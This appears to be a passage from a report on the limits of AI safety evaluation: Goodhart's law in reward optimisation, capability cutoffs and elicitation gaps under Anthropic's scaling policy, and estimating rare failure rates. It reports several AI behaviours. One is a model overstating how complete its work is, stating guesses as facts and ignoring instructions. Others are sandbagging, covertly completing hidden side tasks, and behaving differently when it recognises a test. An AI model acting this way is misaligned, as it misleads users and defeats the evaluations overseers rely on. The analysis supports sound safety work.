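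A limit on the largest error gives much better protection than a low average error. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes a short proof that if the proxy is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ for every available policy, then the policy with the highest proxy score has a true value at most $2\varepsilon$ below that of the best policy. The gap can reach $2\varepsilon$ because the chosen policy's score may be $\varepsilon$ too high and the best policy's score $\varepsilon$ too low. Accuracy on a test set provides no such limit, as the story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues suggest.

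### Two directions and a wall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) explains geometrically why true reward can rise and then fall. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Any reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so it corresponds to a direction in this space. The proxy and the true reward are two directions separated by an angle $\theta$.

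Training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If $\theta$ is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face it has to turn and slide along it. Suppose the face turns the path by an angle $\varphi$ away from the proxy's direction, and the true reward lies on the other side. With both rewards scaled to length one, each unit of movement adds $\cos\varphi$ to the proxy and $\cos(\theta+\varphi)$ to the true reward. The second number is negative when $\theta+\varphi$ is more than 90 degrees, which is the same as

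$$\cos\varphi < \sin\theta.$$

This gives a stopping rule. A designer who knows that the angle is at most $\theta$ should stop once the proxy gains less than $\sin\theta$ per unit of movement. For 30 degrees, the limit is 0.5. If a face turns the path by 50 degrees, the proxy still gains 0.64, so training continues and the true reward rises by 0.17 per unit. But if the designer assumed 30 degrees and the real angle is 50, training still continues while the true reward falls by 0.17 per unit.

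Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids of at most 14 by 14 squares. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. When the angle was correct, the stopping rule prevented every such fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the angle is too small, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

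### Can anyone locate the turning point in advance?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can know beforehand at what point optimising a general-purpose AI system becomes harmful. Training never satisfies its objective exactly, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and optimisers stop short of the best solution. The objective is also only a proxy for what developers want. Strong optimisation can make the resulting error harmful, depending on the tail of its distribution, which nobody can determine without a mathematical description of the true goal. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

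Some error will almost certainly always remain. But an error that is small for every policy does little harm, as the $2\varepsilon$ bound shows, so the argument depends on how large the error becomes for the policies that optimisation selects.

The claim about tails comes from proofs about particular distributions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, showed that the tail of the error determines whether too much optimisation is merely useless or actually harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, then allowed the error to depend on the goal. Suppose both follow normal distributions, with variances $a$ for the goal and $b$ for the error, and covariance $c$. Among options that score above a high level $m$, the goal averages about

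$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

This is positive whenever the goal varies more than the error, so optimisation remains useful.

The result is very different in their heavy-tailed example, where the goal averages 1 and cannot fall below zero, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. If the probability of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$, the goal averages only about 1/10,000 among options that score above 100. If the probability is $1/t^3$, which is a lighter tail, the average is about 1/1,000,000. A lighter tail can therefore do more damage, so the tail's weight alone does not determine the outcome. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs cover specific families of distributions. Their view that harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI remains a conjecture.

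The argument is weakest where it assumes that nobody can measure the error because nobody can write down the goal. People can often judge an outcome they could not have specified. Neth suggests optimising a proxy until things get worse and then stopping, which requires only a sense of whether they are improving. In the line example, checking the true value at $x=4$, 5 and 6 gives 24, 25 and 24, which reveals the peak without any formula.

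However, these checks find the peak only after the optimiser has passed it. A narrower claim therefore holds: developers cannot find the turning point from the proxy's score alone. To find it in advance, they need either independent measurements or an assumption about the true value. Stopping late is acceptable if the damage is reversible and people can still switch the system off. The argument also weakens the case for its own remedy, limiting optimisation, because developers who cannot locate the turning point cannot tell whether a given limit is low enough.

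### Very large numbers of outcomes

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a reward function must contain to be safe. They consider an agent that understands its environment and maximises a fixed reward based only on outcomes. They call its performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between two baselines. The first is the value of acting with no knowledge, as when a robot with random controls falls over and lies there. The second, which could be far lower, is the value of skilfully maximising a reward unrelated to what people want.

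To stay above the threshold, the reward function must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(v)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(u)\big)$$

bits of information about the true reward. Here $v$ is the threshold, $u$ is a number slightly above the worse baseline, and $\text{Bern}$ denotes a coin flip with the given probability. The number $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, taking the outcome for which that chance is highest. A small $p$ makes the requirement larger because an outcome that people would like may be unattainable, so the reward function has to identify many alternatives.

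With $v=0.5$ and $u=0.001$, the divergence is about 4 bits. If $p$ is one in a billion, the reward function needs about 4 billion bits. A human choice between two outcomes provides at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 billion comparisons. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for an agent that maintains a company's software, with perhaps terabytes needed to describe each of millions or billions of outcomes.

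The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. The straight line makes the opposite assumption, that two measurements are enough to predict the value everywhere. Real reward models lie in between. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a value, and $p$ becomes the chance of attaining at least one outcome in a group. They argue that a group will be about as hard to attain as a single outcome, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all.

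Grouping outcomes can greatly reduce $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability that an outcome, or at least one outcome in a group, is attainable. If a group contains 1,000 outcomes, each attainable with an independent probability of one in 1,000, the chance that at least one is attainable is 63%. $1/p$ is therefore 1,000 for a single outcome but only 1.6 for the group. The theorem proves that catastrophe follows from its assumptions, but it is unknown whether a reward model trained on broad human judgements meets them.

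Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result for optimisation limited by a KL penalty. However little information people provide, some combination of reward function and optimisation strength does better than acting with no knowledge, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The proof shows that a suitable strength exists, but not how to find it.

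### Pessimistic estimates

One remedy is to lower the estimated reward where the data are thin. For a reward that is linear in its features, a pessimistic estimate is

$$\hat\theta\cdot\phi(x) - k\sqrt{\phi(x)^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi(x)},$$

where $\hat\theta$ contains the fitted weights, $\Sigma$ describes the uncertainty about them, and $k$ sets the degree of caution. Plain maximum likelihood chooses the weights that make the observed comparisons most probable and makes no deduction.

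*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* gives an example in which maximum likelihood fails. People compare two bad actions many times, but only once do they compare either of them with a better action. There is about a 26% chance that this single comparison favours the worse action, and maximum likelihood may then choose a bad action. The expected loss stays above 0.1 however often people compare the two bad actions. The pessimistic version penalises actions whose estimated value depends on that single comparison. Its loss shrinks towards zero as the data grow, because the data cover the features that matter for the best action.

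This guarantee assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. In the line example, if each of the two measurements has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, subtracting two standard errors gives an estimate of 23.8 at $x=4$, just below the true 24. The estimate is 28.5 at $x=5$, where the true value is 25, and 51.6 at $x=10$, where the true value is zero. The point where the estimate overtakes the true reward moves from 3 to just above 4, and the estimate still has no maximum. Repeating the measurements at $x=1$ and $x=3$ would make the deduction smaller and move this point back towards 3.

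The deduction accounts for uncertainty about the line's slope and height, but not for the possibility that the true value curves. A developer could allow for curvature by using

$$6x + 3 - c\,|(x-1)(x-3)|.$$

In this example, the estimate is cautious everywhere if $c$ is at least 1. With $c=2$, an optimiser stops at $x=3.5$, where the true value is 22.75. With $c=0.5$, it stops at $x=8$, where the true value is 16 but the estimate is 33.5. The estimate stays cautious outside the data only if the assumed limit on curvature is correct, and two measurements are not enough to establish that.

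### Ensembles

Developers can estimate uncertainty with an ensemble of several reward models, trained for example from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. They can then use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty that grows with the models' disagreement. Either method helps with errors that differ between the models.

An ensemble cannot detect errors that all its models share. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1, half of it from a mistake they all share. Averaging ten models reduces the variance to 0.55, whereas averaging ten independent models would reduce it to 0.1. Adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5, and their disagreement does not reveal the shared mistake. For example, ten lines fitted to separate noisy measurements at $x=1$ and $x=3$ would have different slopes, but almost certainly all ten would keep rising as $x$ increases. Neth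 makes the same point about omitted features, which every proxy in a set may lack. An ensemble's estimates are therefore most likely to remain cautious outside the training data when its models rely on different features or kinds of evidence.

### Conservative concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, proposed restricting a system to options that fit a conservative concept, which is a simple rule that includes the known good examples and as little else as possible. If the good examples are 3, 5, 13 and 19, "odd numbers from 3 to 19" is more conservative than "odd numbers", which admits numbers vastly larger than any of the examples. In the reward example, a similar rule would keep $x$ between 1 and 3. The optimiser would choose 3 and obtain a true value of 21, which is 4 less than the value at $x=5$.

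Because the optimiser stays within the range of the data, this kind of caution does not depend on how the true value behaves outside it. It can still fail if the features that define the boundary leave out something that matters. If the people who chose the examples had prime numbers in mind, the rule from 3 to 19 still wrongly includes 9 and 15. A robot cook that stays within the range of ingredients in a few safe meals may still serve a poisonous one if nobody thought to record whether the meals contained poison.

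Observed ranges also become less restrictive as the number of features grows. With ten independent features, an answer in the top 5% on every one can lie within all the ranges, even though that combination occurs only about once in ten trillion answers. An optimiser that scores better with high values of each feature will push towards that combination. A system could instead propose unusual options and wait for a person to approve them, but its safety would then depend on whether that person could recognise a harmful one.

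## What does a score below a capability cutoff rule out?

Developers also go beyond their data when they release a model because it failed a test of dangerous skills. The score measures how one version of the model performed on one day with particular tools and instructions, but the developer concludes from it that nobody will be able to use the model for a dangerous task before the next round of tests.

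### Four premises

A capability cutoff stands in for a threshold of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Getting from a score below the cutoff to a model below the threshold takes four premises:

1. The model fails the test.
2. The test is easier than the dangerous task, so any model able to do the task would pass.
3. The testers drew out at least as much of the model's ability as an attacker could.
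4. A buffer between the cutoff and the threshold covers any progress before the next test.

Effective compute puts the last two premises on a common scale. Suppose that models become able to do the dangerous task at effective compute $D$, and that the developer chooses a test they begin to pass at $D/B$, where $B$ is the buffer. Let $e$ be the elicitation gap, which means that an attacker gets as much out of the model as the testers would get from one with $e$ times the effective compute. Let $g$ be the growth in effective compute before the next test. For a model just below the cutoff, the signed error in powers of ten is

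$$\log_{10}\frac{B}{e\,g}.$$

A buffer ($B$) can cover both weak elicitation ($e$) and growth ($g$), but the two multiply, so a moderate amount of each can use it up. The cutoff is conservative only while $e \times g$ is less than $B$.

This calculation assumes the second premise, that skills arrive in a fixed order, so a model that can't do the easier task can't do the harder one either. If a test is badly graded, its scores may not follow that order. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report on tests and safeguards released with the model in September, describes a biology test whose automated grading could reject approaches that might work and accept others that would not. Anthropic plans to retire the test.

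### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company assesses and responds to catastrophic risks, is the best-documented attempt to set a safety buffer and a testing interval in advance. The first version, from September 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute and tests every three months.

Suppose that effective compute rises fourfold between two tests, and that better post-training, which includes fine-tuning and new tools, improves the model as much as a further fivefold increase would. Together they are equivalent to a twentyfold increase, more than three times the sixfold buffer, and the signed error is $\log_{10}(6/20) \approx -0.52$. With a fourfold rise in compute, the buffer has room for post-training gains equivalent to only a 1.5-fold increase.

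A fivefold gain was not an extreme assumption at the time. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed post-training improvements and converted each into the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The models studied are now old. Each figure also applies to a particular benchmark, so the gains need not multiply when a developer combines several improvements.

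The buffer also runs out faster when progress speeds up. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) illustrates a year of ordinary progress with threefold increases in both compute and algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold increase overall. At twice that rate, two years of progress would fit into one, for an 81-fold increase. The middle row of the table combines Ansari's fourfold yearly growth in compute with Ho and colleagues' sixfold yearly improvement in algorithms.

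| Yearly growth in effective compute | Growth in three months | Growth in six months | Time until a sixfold buffer runs out | The same, with a fivefold elicitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 1.7-fold | 3.0-fold | 9.8 months | 1.0 month |
| 24-fold | 2.2-fold | 4.9-fold | 6.8 months | 0.7 months |
| 81-fold | 3.0-fold | 9.0-fold | 4.9 months | 0.5 months |

With perfect elicitation, tests every six months are frequent enough at the first two rates but not at the third. Testing after every fourfold rise in effective compute adapts better, because the tests come closer together as progress speeds up. Neither schedule is adequate when there is a fivefold elicitation gap.

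In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It wrote that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so staff had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. This reasoning assumes that improvement will stay smooth under conditions nobody has tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities will change suddenly with scale.

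The 2024 version of the policy replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect results. It also replaced the three-month interval, so that Anthropic would run comprehensive tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. The company had finished its most recent tests three days late to improve elicitation, and it found that the short interval led teams to sacrifice quality for frequency.

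A longer interval between tests can be safer if the extra time goes into elicitation. At the ninefold rate, moving from three months to six raises growth between tests from 1.7-fold to 3.0-fold, so the longer interval is safer if better elicitation shrinks the gap by a factor of more than 1.7. At the 81-fold rate, the gap would have to shrink by a factor of more than three.

### How much ability did the testers draw out?

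Because a score depends on elicitation, it is only a lower bound on ability, and OpenAI has described the results of one-time elicitation this way. But a developer who wants to rule out a danger needs an upper bound. The third premise is that no attacker will do better than the testers, which would make the score an upper bound as well.

Simple omissions can make that assumption false. Anthropic's 2024 review found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-n sampling and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. The company judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. Still, repeated attempts alone can move a model past a 50% cutoff. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in seven independent attempts.

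Refusals can also lower a score. A model trained to decline harmful requests may fail a test of weapons knowledge even if it has the knowledge, so developers test a "helpful-only" version without this training. Several of Anthropic's scores for Mythos 5.1 came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which still occasionally refused or underperformed. The testers also suspected that the snapshot's scientific weaknesses were more pronounced than the finished model's. Both problems would make the scores understate what the finished model can do. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the finished model and kept its conclusions, with modestly reduced confidence.

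Useful context can raise a score without any change to the model. Anthropic repeated a test in which models design biological sequences and predict their properties, this time giving each model eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. With the reports, Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure, and its predecessors did better on all but one. An attacker who keeps notes on what has worked could get a similar benefit.

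How much a model helps also depends on who is using it. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero on a scale from 0 to 4. Averaging these ratings would be a poor guide to risk, because the attackers who matter most are those who get the most out of the model. Anthropic accepts that getting a model to show its full scientific ability is difficult and error-prone even for experienced researchers.

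The elicitation gap can keep growing after release. Users share better instructions and build better tools, so a test that drew out as much capability as any attacker could in September may fall short by the following March, even if the developer doesn't change the model.

### When every model passes

Failing an easy test is good evidence that a model cannot do something harder, but passing is weak evidence that it can. Once every new model passes, the test is saturated and can no longer show that any of them is safe.

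In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. METR could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities and concluded that doing so by testing alone would require more hard tasks. It still judged Mythos 5 unlikely to be able to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement on earlier trends and information from Anthropic as well as the tests.

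By September, Anthropic had stopped running many of its automated tests of AI research ability because recent models had beaten the best human scores on them. Its biology tests had also become much less reassuring. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long tasks relevant to known biological weapons, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. The model scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts.

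When models saturate a test, developers write a harder one, and this gradually undermines the second premise. Each new test is closer to the dangerous task than the last. Eventually a test may be harder than the task in some respect, and a model could fail the test but succeed at the task.

Anthropic's CoBench is a recent test that models have not yet saturated. A model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date, and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored less. This is the right form of argument, because diagnosing known problems should be easier than doing all of a researcher's work. But the 85% is a judgement, and the scores do not track usefulness exactly. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below an earlier model, Opus 5, although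 staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. This is possibly because it ran shorter investigations with the same budget, in which case the test partly failed to elicit what it could do.

On a test of running influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Those are good reasons to doubt the result, but if a low score would have counted as reassurance, the test could only support a release.

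### Judgement in place of a cutoff

As tests saturate, findings of "below threshold" rest more on expert judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, states that the company cannot specify in advance which tests would decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It would instead make a case from all the available evidence.

Mythos 5.1, for example, would cross Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if it could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. It exceeded Anthropic's first benchmark of notable ability on both relevant automated tests, which on one of them meant doing better than three-quarters of the human participants. Anthropic still placed it below the threshold because experts who worked with it found that it rarely had new ideas, accepted weak plans and sometimes misrepresented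 earlier research. Biologists gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4, and no expert has yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading expert.

The evidence also included an exercise in which teams of biologists used AI to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists and three did not. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. With only five teams, the exercise could not have settled much, because even if the specialist teams had finished first and second, that result would occur by chance one time in ten.

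Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the next model, Mythos 5.2, also falls below the novel-weapons threshold, but asks what result would have put it above. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the new model's submissions without it, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Anthropic did not say how many days would be too many. Without a limit, modest increases can continue indefinitely, and Mowshowitz doubts that the method will catch a sudden change in advance.

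For AI research, Anthropic relied mainly on its own staff, who had used Mythos 5.1 in their daily work before its release. They reported that it stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was and ignored important instructions. Because these observations come from real work, they are less open than benchmark results to the objection that the test was the wrong one. But they come from employees of the company that wanted to release the model, and nobody outside the company can repeat them.

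Outside evaluators only partly make up for this. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers and thought full automation of AI research was unlikely, though it was uncertain.

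### A threshold for the pace of research

This approach is most clearly limited when the ability being tested is automating AI research and development. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for this ability, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Ruling it out required more subjective assessments than the company wanted. Anthropic therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

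Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy defined the threshold as a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, because doubling what researchers do does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Version 3.4, from July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that models become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen over an extended period without them. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of that doubling.

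The July revision also excludes acceleration that only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its former rate without AI, and AI restored it to the old rate. AI would have doubled the pace, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic excludes this case because such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of self-reinforcing improvement. The company acknowledges that it has found this difficult to put into practice. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December.

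METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version of the same report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

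A later estimate leaves even more room for disagreement. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR found capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. That range extends too far on both sides of the cutoff to settle which side the company is on. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) takes the same evidence to show that Anthropic had already crossed the cutoff. Outsiders can do little to resolve the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

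On 9 November, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 placed the model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. The next day, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

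Using expectations is a sensible way to deal with delay. Anthropic had warned investors that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after the fact, and later added that this had already happened. Any such delay uses up part of the buffer. If progress doubled to the 81-fold rate in the table and the change took three months to notice, effective compute would triple before anyone responded. However, outsiders cannot check a forecast when the developer withholds the evidence for it.

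### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, in which case its score describes only how it behaves when tested. For capability tests, the main worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Anthropic's monitoring found no instance of this in Mythos 5.1. But the model was among the best the company had tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected, so this finding is less reassuring than it would be for a model less able to hide what it does.

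Models appear to be recognising tests more often. According to cheema's forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to examine transcripts from a behavioural audit of its models. An AI judge connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The audit looked for misconduct, not dangerous skills, and these percentages do not show whether awareness made the models behave better or worse. The post's main objection is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

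If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured rate of misconduct could be much too low. Suppose that testers find 10 cases of misconduct in 1,000 transcripts, and that in 430 of the others the model recognised the test and this suppressed any misconduct. If the remaining 570 are typical, the true rate is about 1.8% instead of 1%. If the model recognises tests mainly in situations where it would otherwise misbehave, the true rate could be as high as 44%. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that awareness of testing may be more common than the company believes.

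### Setting the cutoff early

Developers can answer many of these objections by deliberately setting cutoffs low. Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds, which are test results that a model should reach before it gets to a critical level of capability. In 2025, its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, although the company judged it to be below the critical level. An earlier alert corresponds to a larger $B$ in the formula for signed error. The buffer would have to be more than twentyfold to cover both a fourfold rise in compute and a fivefold elicitation gap.

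Developers can also adopt safeguards without deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It now treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, though it concedes this is hard to establish with full confidence. The protections include filters on the model's conversations, controls on who may bypass those filters, and measures against theft. Anthropic has also restricted some biological research uses of Mythos 5.1, even though it placed the model below the threshold for novel weapons.

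Applying safeguards regardless of the test result is the strongest reply to the problems of elicitation and saturation. An underestimate of the model's ability then does much less damage, and safety depends on how well the safeguards work.

Precaution is harder to sustain when the safeguards are expensive or nobody has built them yet. For automated AI research, Anthropic's recommendations to the industry include security against the most capable attackers not bound by a credible safety regime, and strong evidence that models have no dangerous goals. The company's own plans are more modest and include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for threats.

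Developers may also move an early cutoff once a model approaches it. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated a certain level of ability to operate and replicate autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In 2024, the company decided that this level did not require them and made it a checkpoint for further evaluation. In 2026, it changed the novel-weapons threshold from AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, by the company's account, its models may give such actors significant help without meeting the new definition. The same revision tightened the threshold in one respect, by lowering the scale of harm required from catastrophes far worse than COVID-19 to ones comparable with it.

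A developer that deliberately sets a cutoff too low will often need to raise it as knowledge improves. To outsiders, though, this correction looks much like raising the cutoff to avoid the consequences of crossing it.

The commitments a developer takes on by crossing a threshold have also changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Since version 3.0, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Anthropic wrote in the November filing announcing that it had met the AI research threshold that it was still evaluating the implications.

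## Can failure rates from small tests be extended to full deployment?

Capability tests measure what a model can do, but developers also need to know how often it will misbehave after release. They have to estimate this from far fewer queries than its users will send.

### No failures in a million tests

The simplest estimate comes from a test without any failures. If a model fails on a share $p$ of queries, then $n$ independent queries will all go well with probability $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when

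$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A failure rate above $3/n$ would have produced at least one failure in 95% or more of such tests, so $3/n$ is a 95% upper limit on the rate. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note on small medical trials, gives a formula for other confidence levels. At 99%, the limit is about $4.6/n$.

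If a test of a million queries produces no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is three per million, which still allows 3,000 failures over a billion queries. Lowering that limit to one per billion would take three billion test queries without a failure.

The limit is conservative only if the testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns that finding no adverse events does not show that a treatment is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If an automated judge misses half of a model's failures, the limit doubles to $6/n$.

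The queries must also be independent. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* pools three trials in which children received several applications of varnish, and one child's reactions may be correlated. The researchers could not estimate the correlation because there were no adverse events, so they calculated limits for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. An AI test with ten rewordings of each of 1,000 requests has the same problem. The limit is 3 in 10,000 if the rewordings are independent, but 3 in 1,000 if all ten rewordings of a request always produce the same result, because there are then only 1,000 independent trials.

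Finally, the limit applies only to the mix of queries that the testers sampled. Suppose that a model answered a million test queries without a failure, but all were in English. If 1% of deployment queries are in other languages and the model fails on one in 1,000 of those, the true failure rate is 10 per million. That is more than three times the limit, and a billion queries would bring 10,000 failures. Testing more English queries would lower the limit without changing the true rate. How often this happens in practice depends on how well developers know what users will ask.

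### A line through the ten highest scores

Counting failures doesn't show how close the other queries came to failing. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always output the most likely next word. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of the requests.

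Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast failures that a test is too small to show. A query's elicitation probability, $p$, is the chance that the model's answer to it will show some bad behaviour. They convert this to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises with $p$ but has no upper limit. They then take the ten highest scores in the test, plot the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least that high, and fit a straight line. Extending the line gives the score that only one query in a million, say, would exceed.

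If the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides $-\ln p$ for the riskiest query by the same factor. In this invented example the factor is 1.5, and the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries.

| One query in | $-\ln p$ | Chance of a bad answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | Forecast |
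| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% | Forecast |

Statistical theory partly supports the straight line. For many distributions, the highest values in large samples approach one of three patterns. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the line is correct far enough into the tail. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel by analogy with how language models improve with longer training. The analogy is a reason to try the Gumbel, but it doesn't prove that a given model's scores will follow it.

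To check the forecasts, they had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability that each of four Claude models would respond with a particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than finding the share of harmful answers in repeated samples. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to $-\ln p$, using all the test queries instead of the ten riskiest.

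The line was off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, and the log-normal fit by 2.4, or a factor of about 250. Forecasts from the line were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, that share rose to 86%. The line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while the log-normal fit did so in 72% and tended to underestimate it by more.

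The log-normal fit did not improve with more data. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a query's elicitation probability would exceed a set level, such as 50%. As the test grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, the line's average error fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.76 orders of magnitude, but the log-normal's rose from 3.3 to 4.0. The larger tests involved rarer behaviours, which may explain part of the rise. But a log-normal fit depends mostly on ordinary queries, and more data on those does not correct a wrong assumption about the extremes.

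In a more realistic check, researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a key piece of harmful information. The forecasts for the worst query were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. All these experiments drew test and deployment queries from the same source, and no deployment was more than 1,000 times larger than its test.

### Why the direction of the error matters

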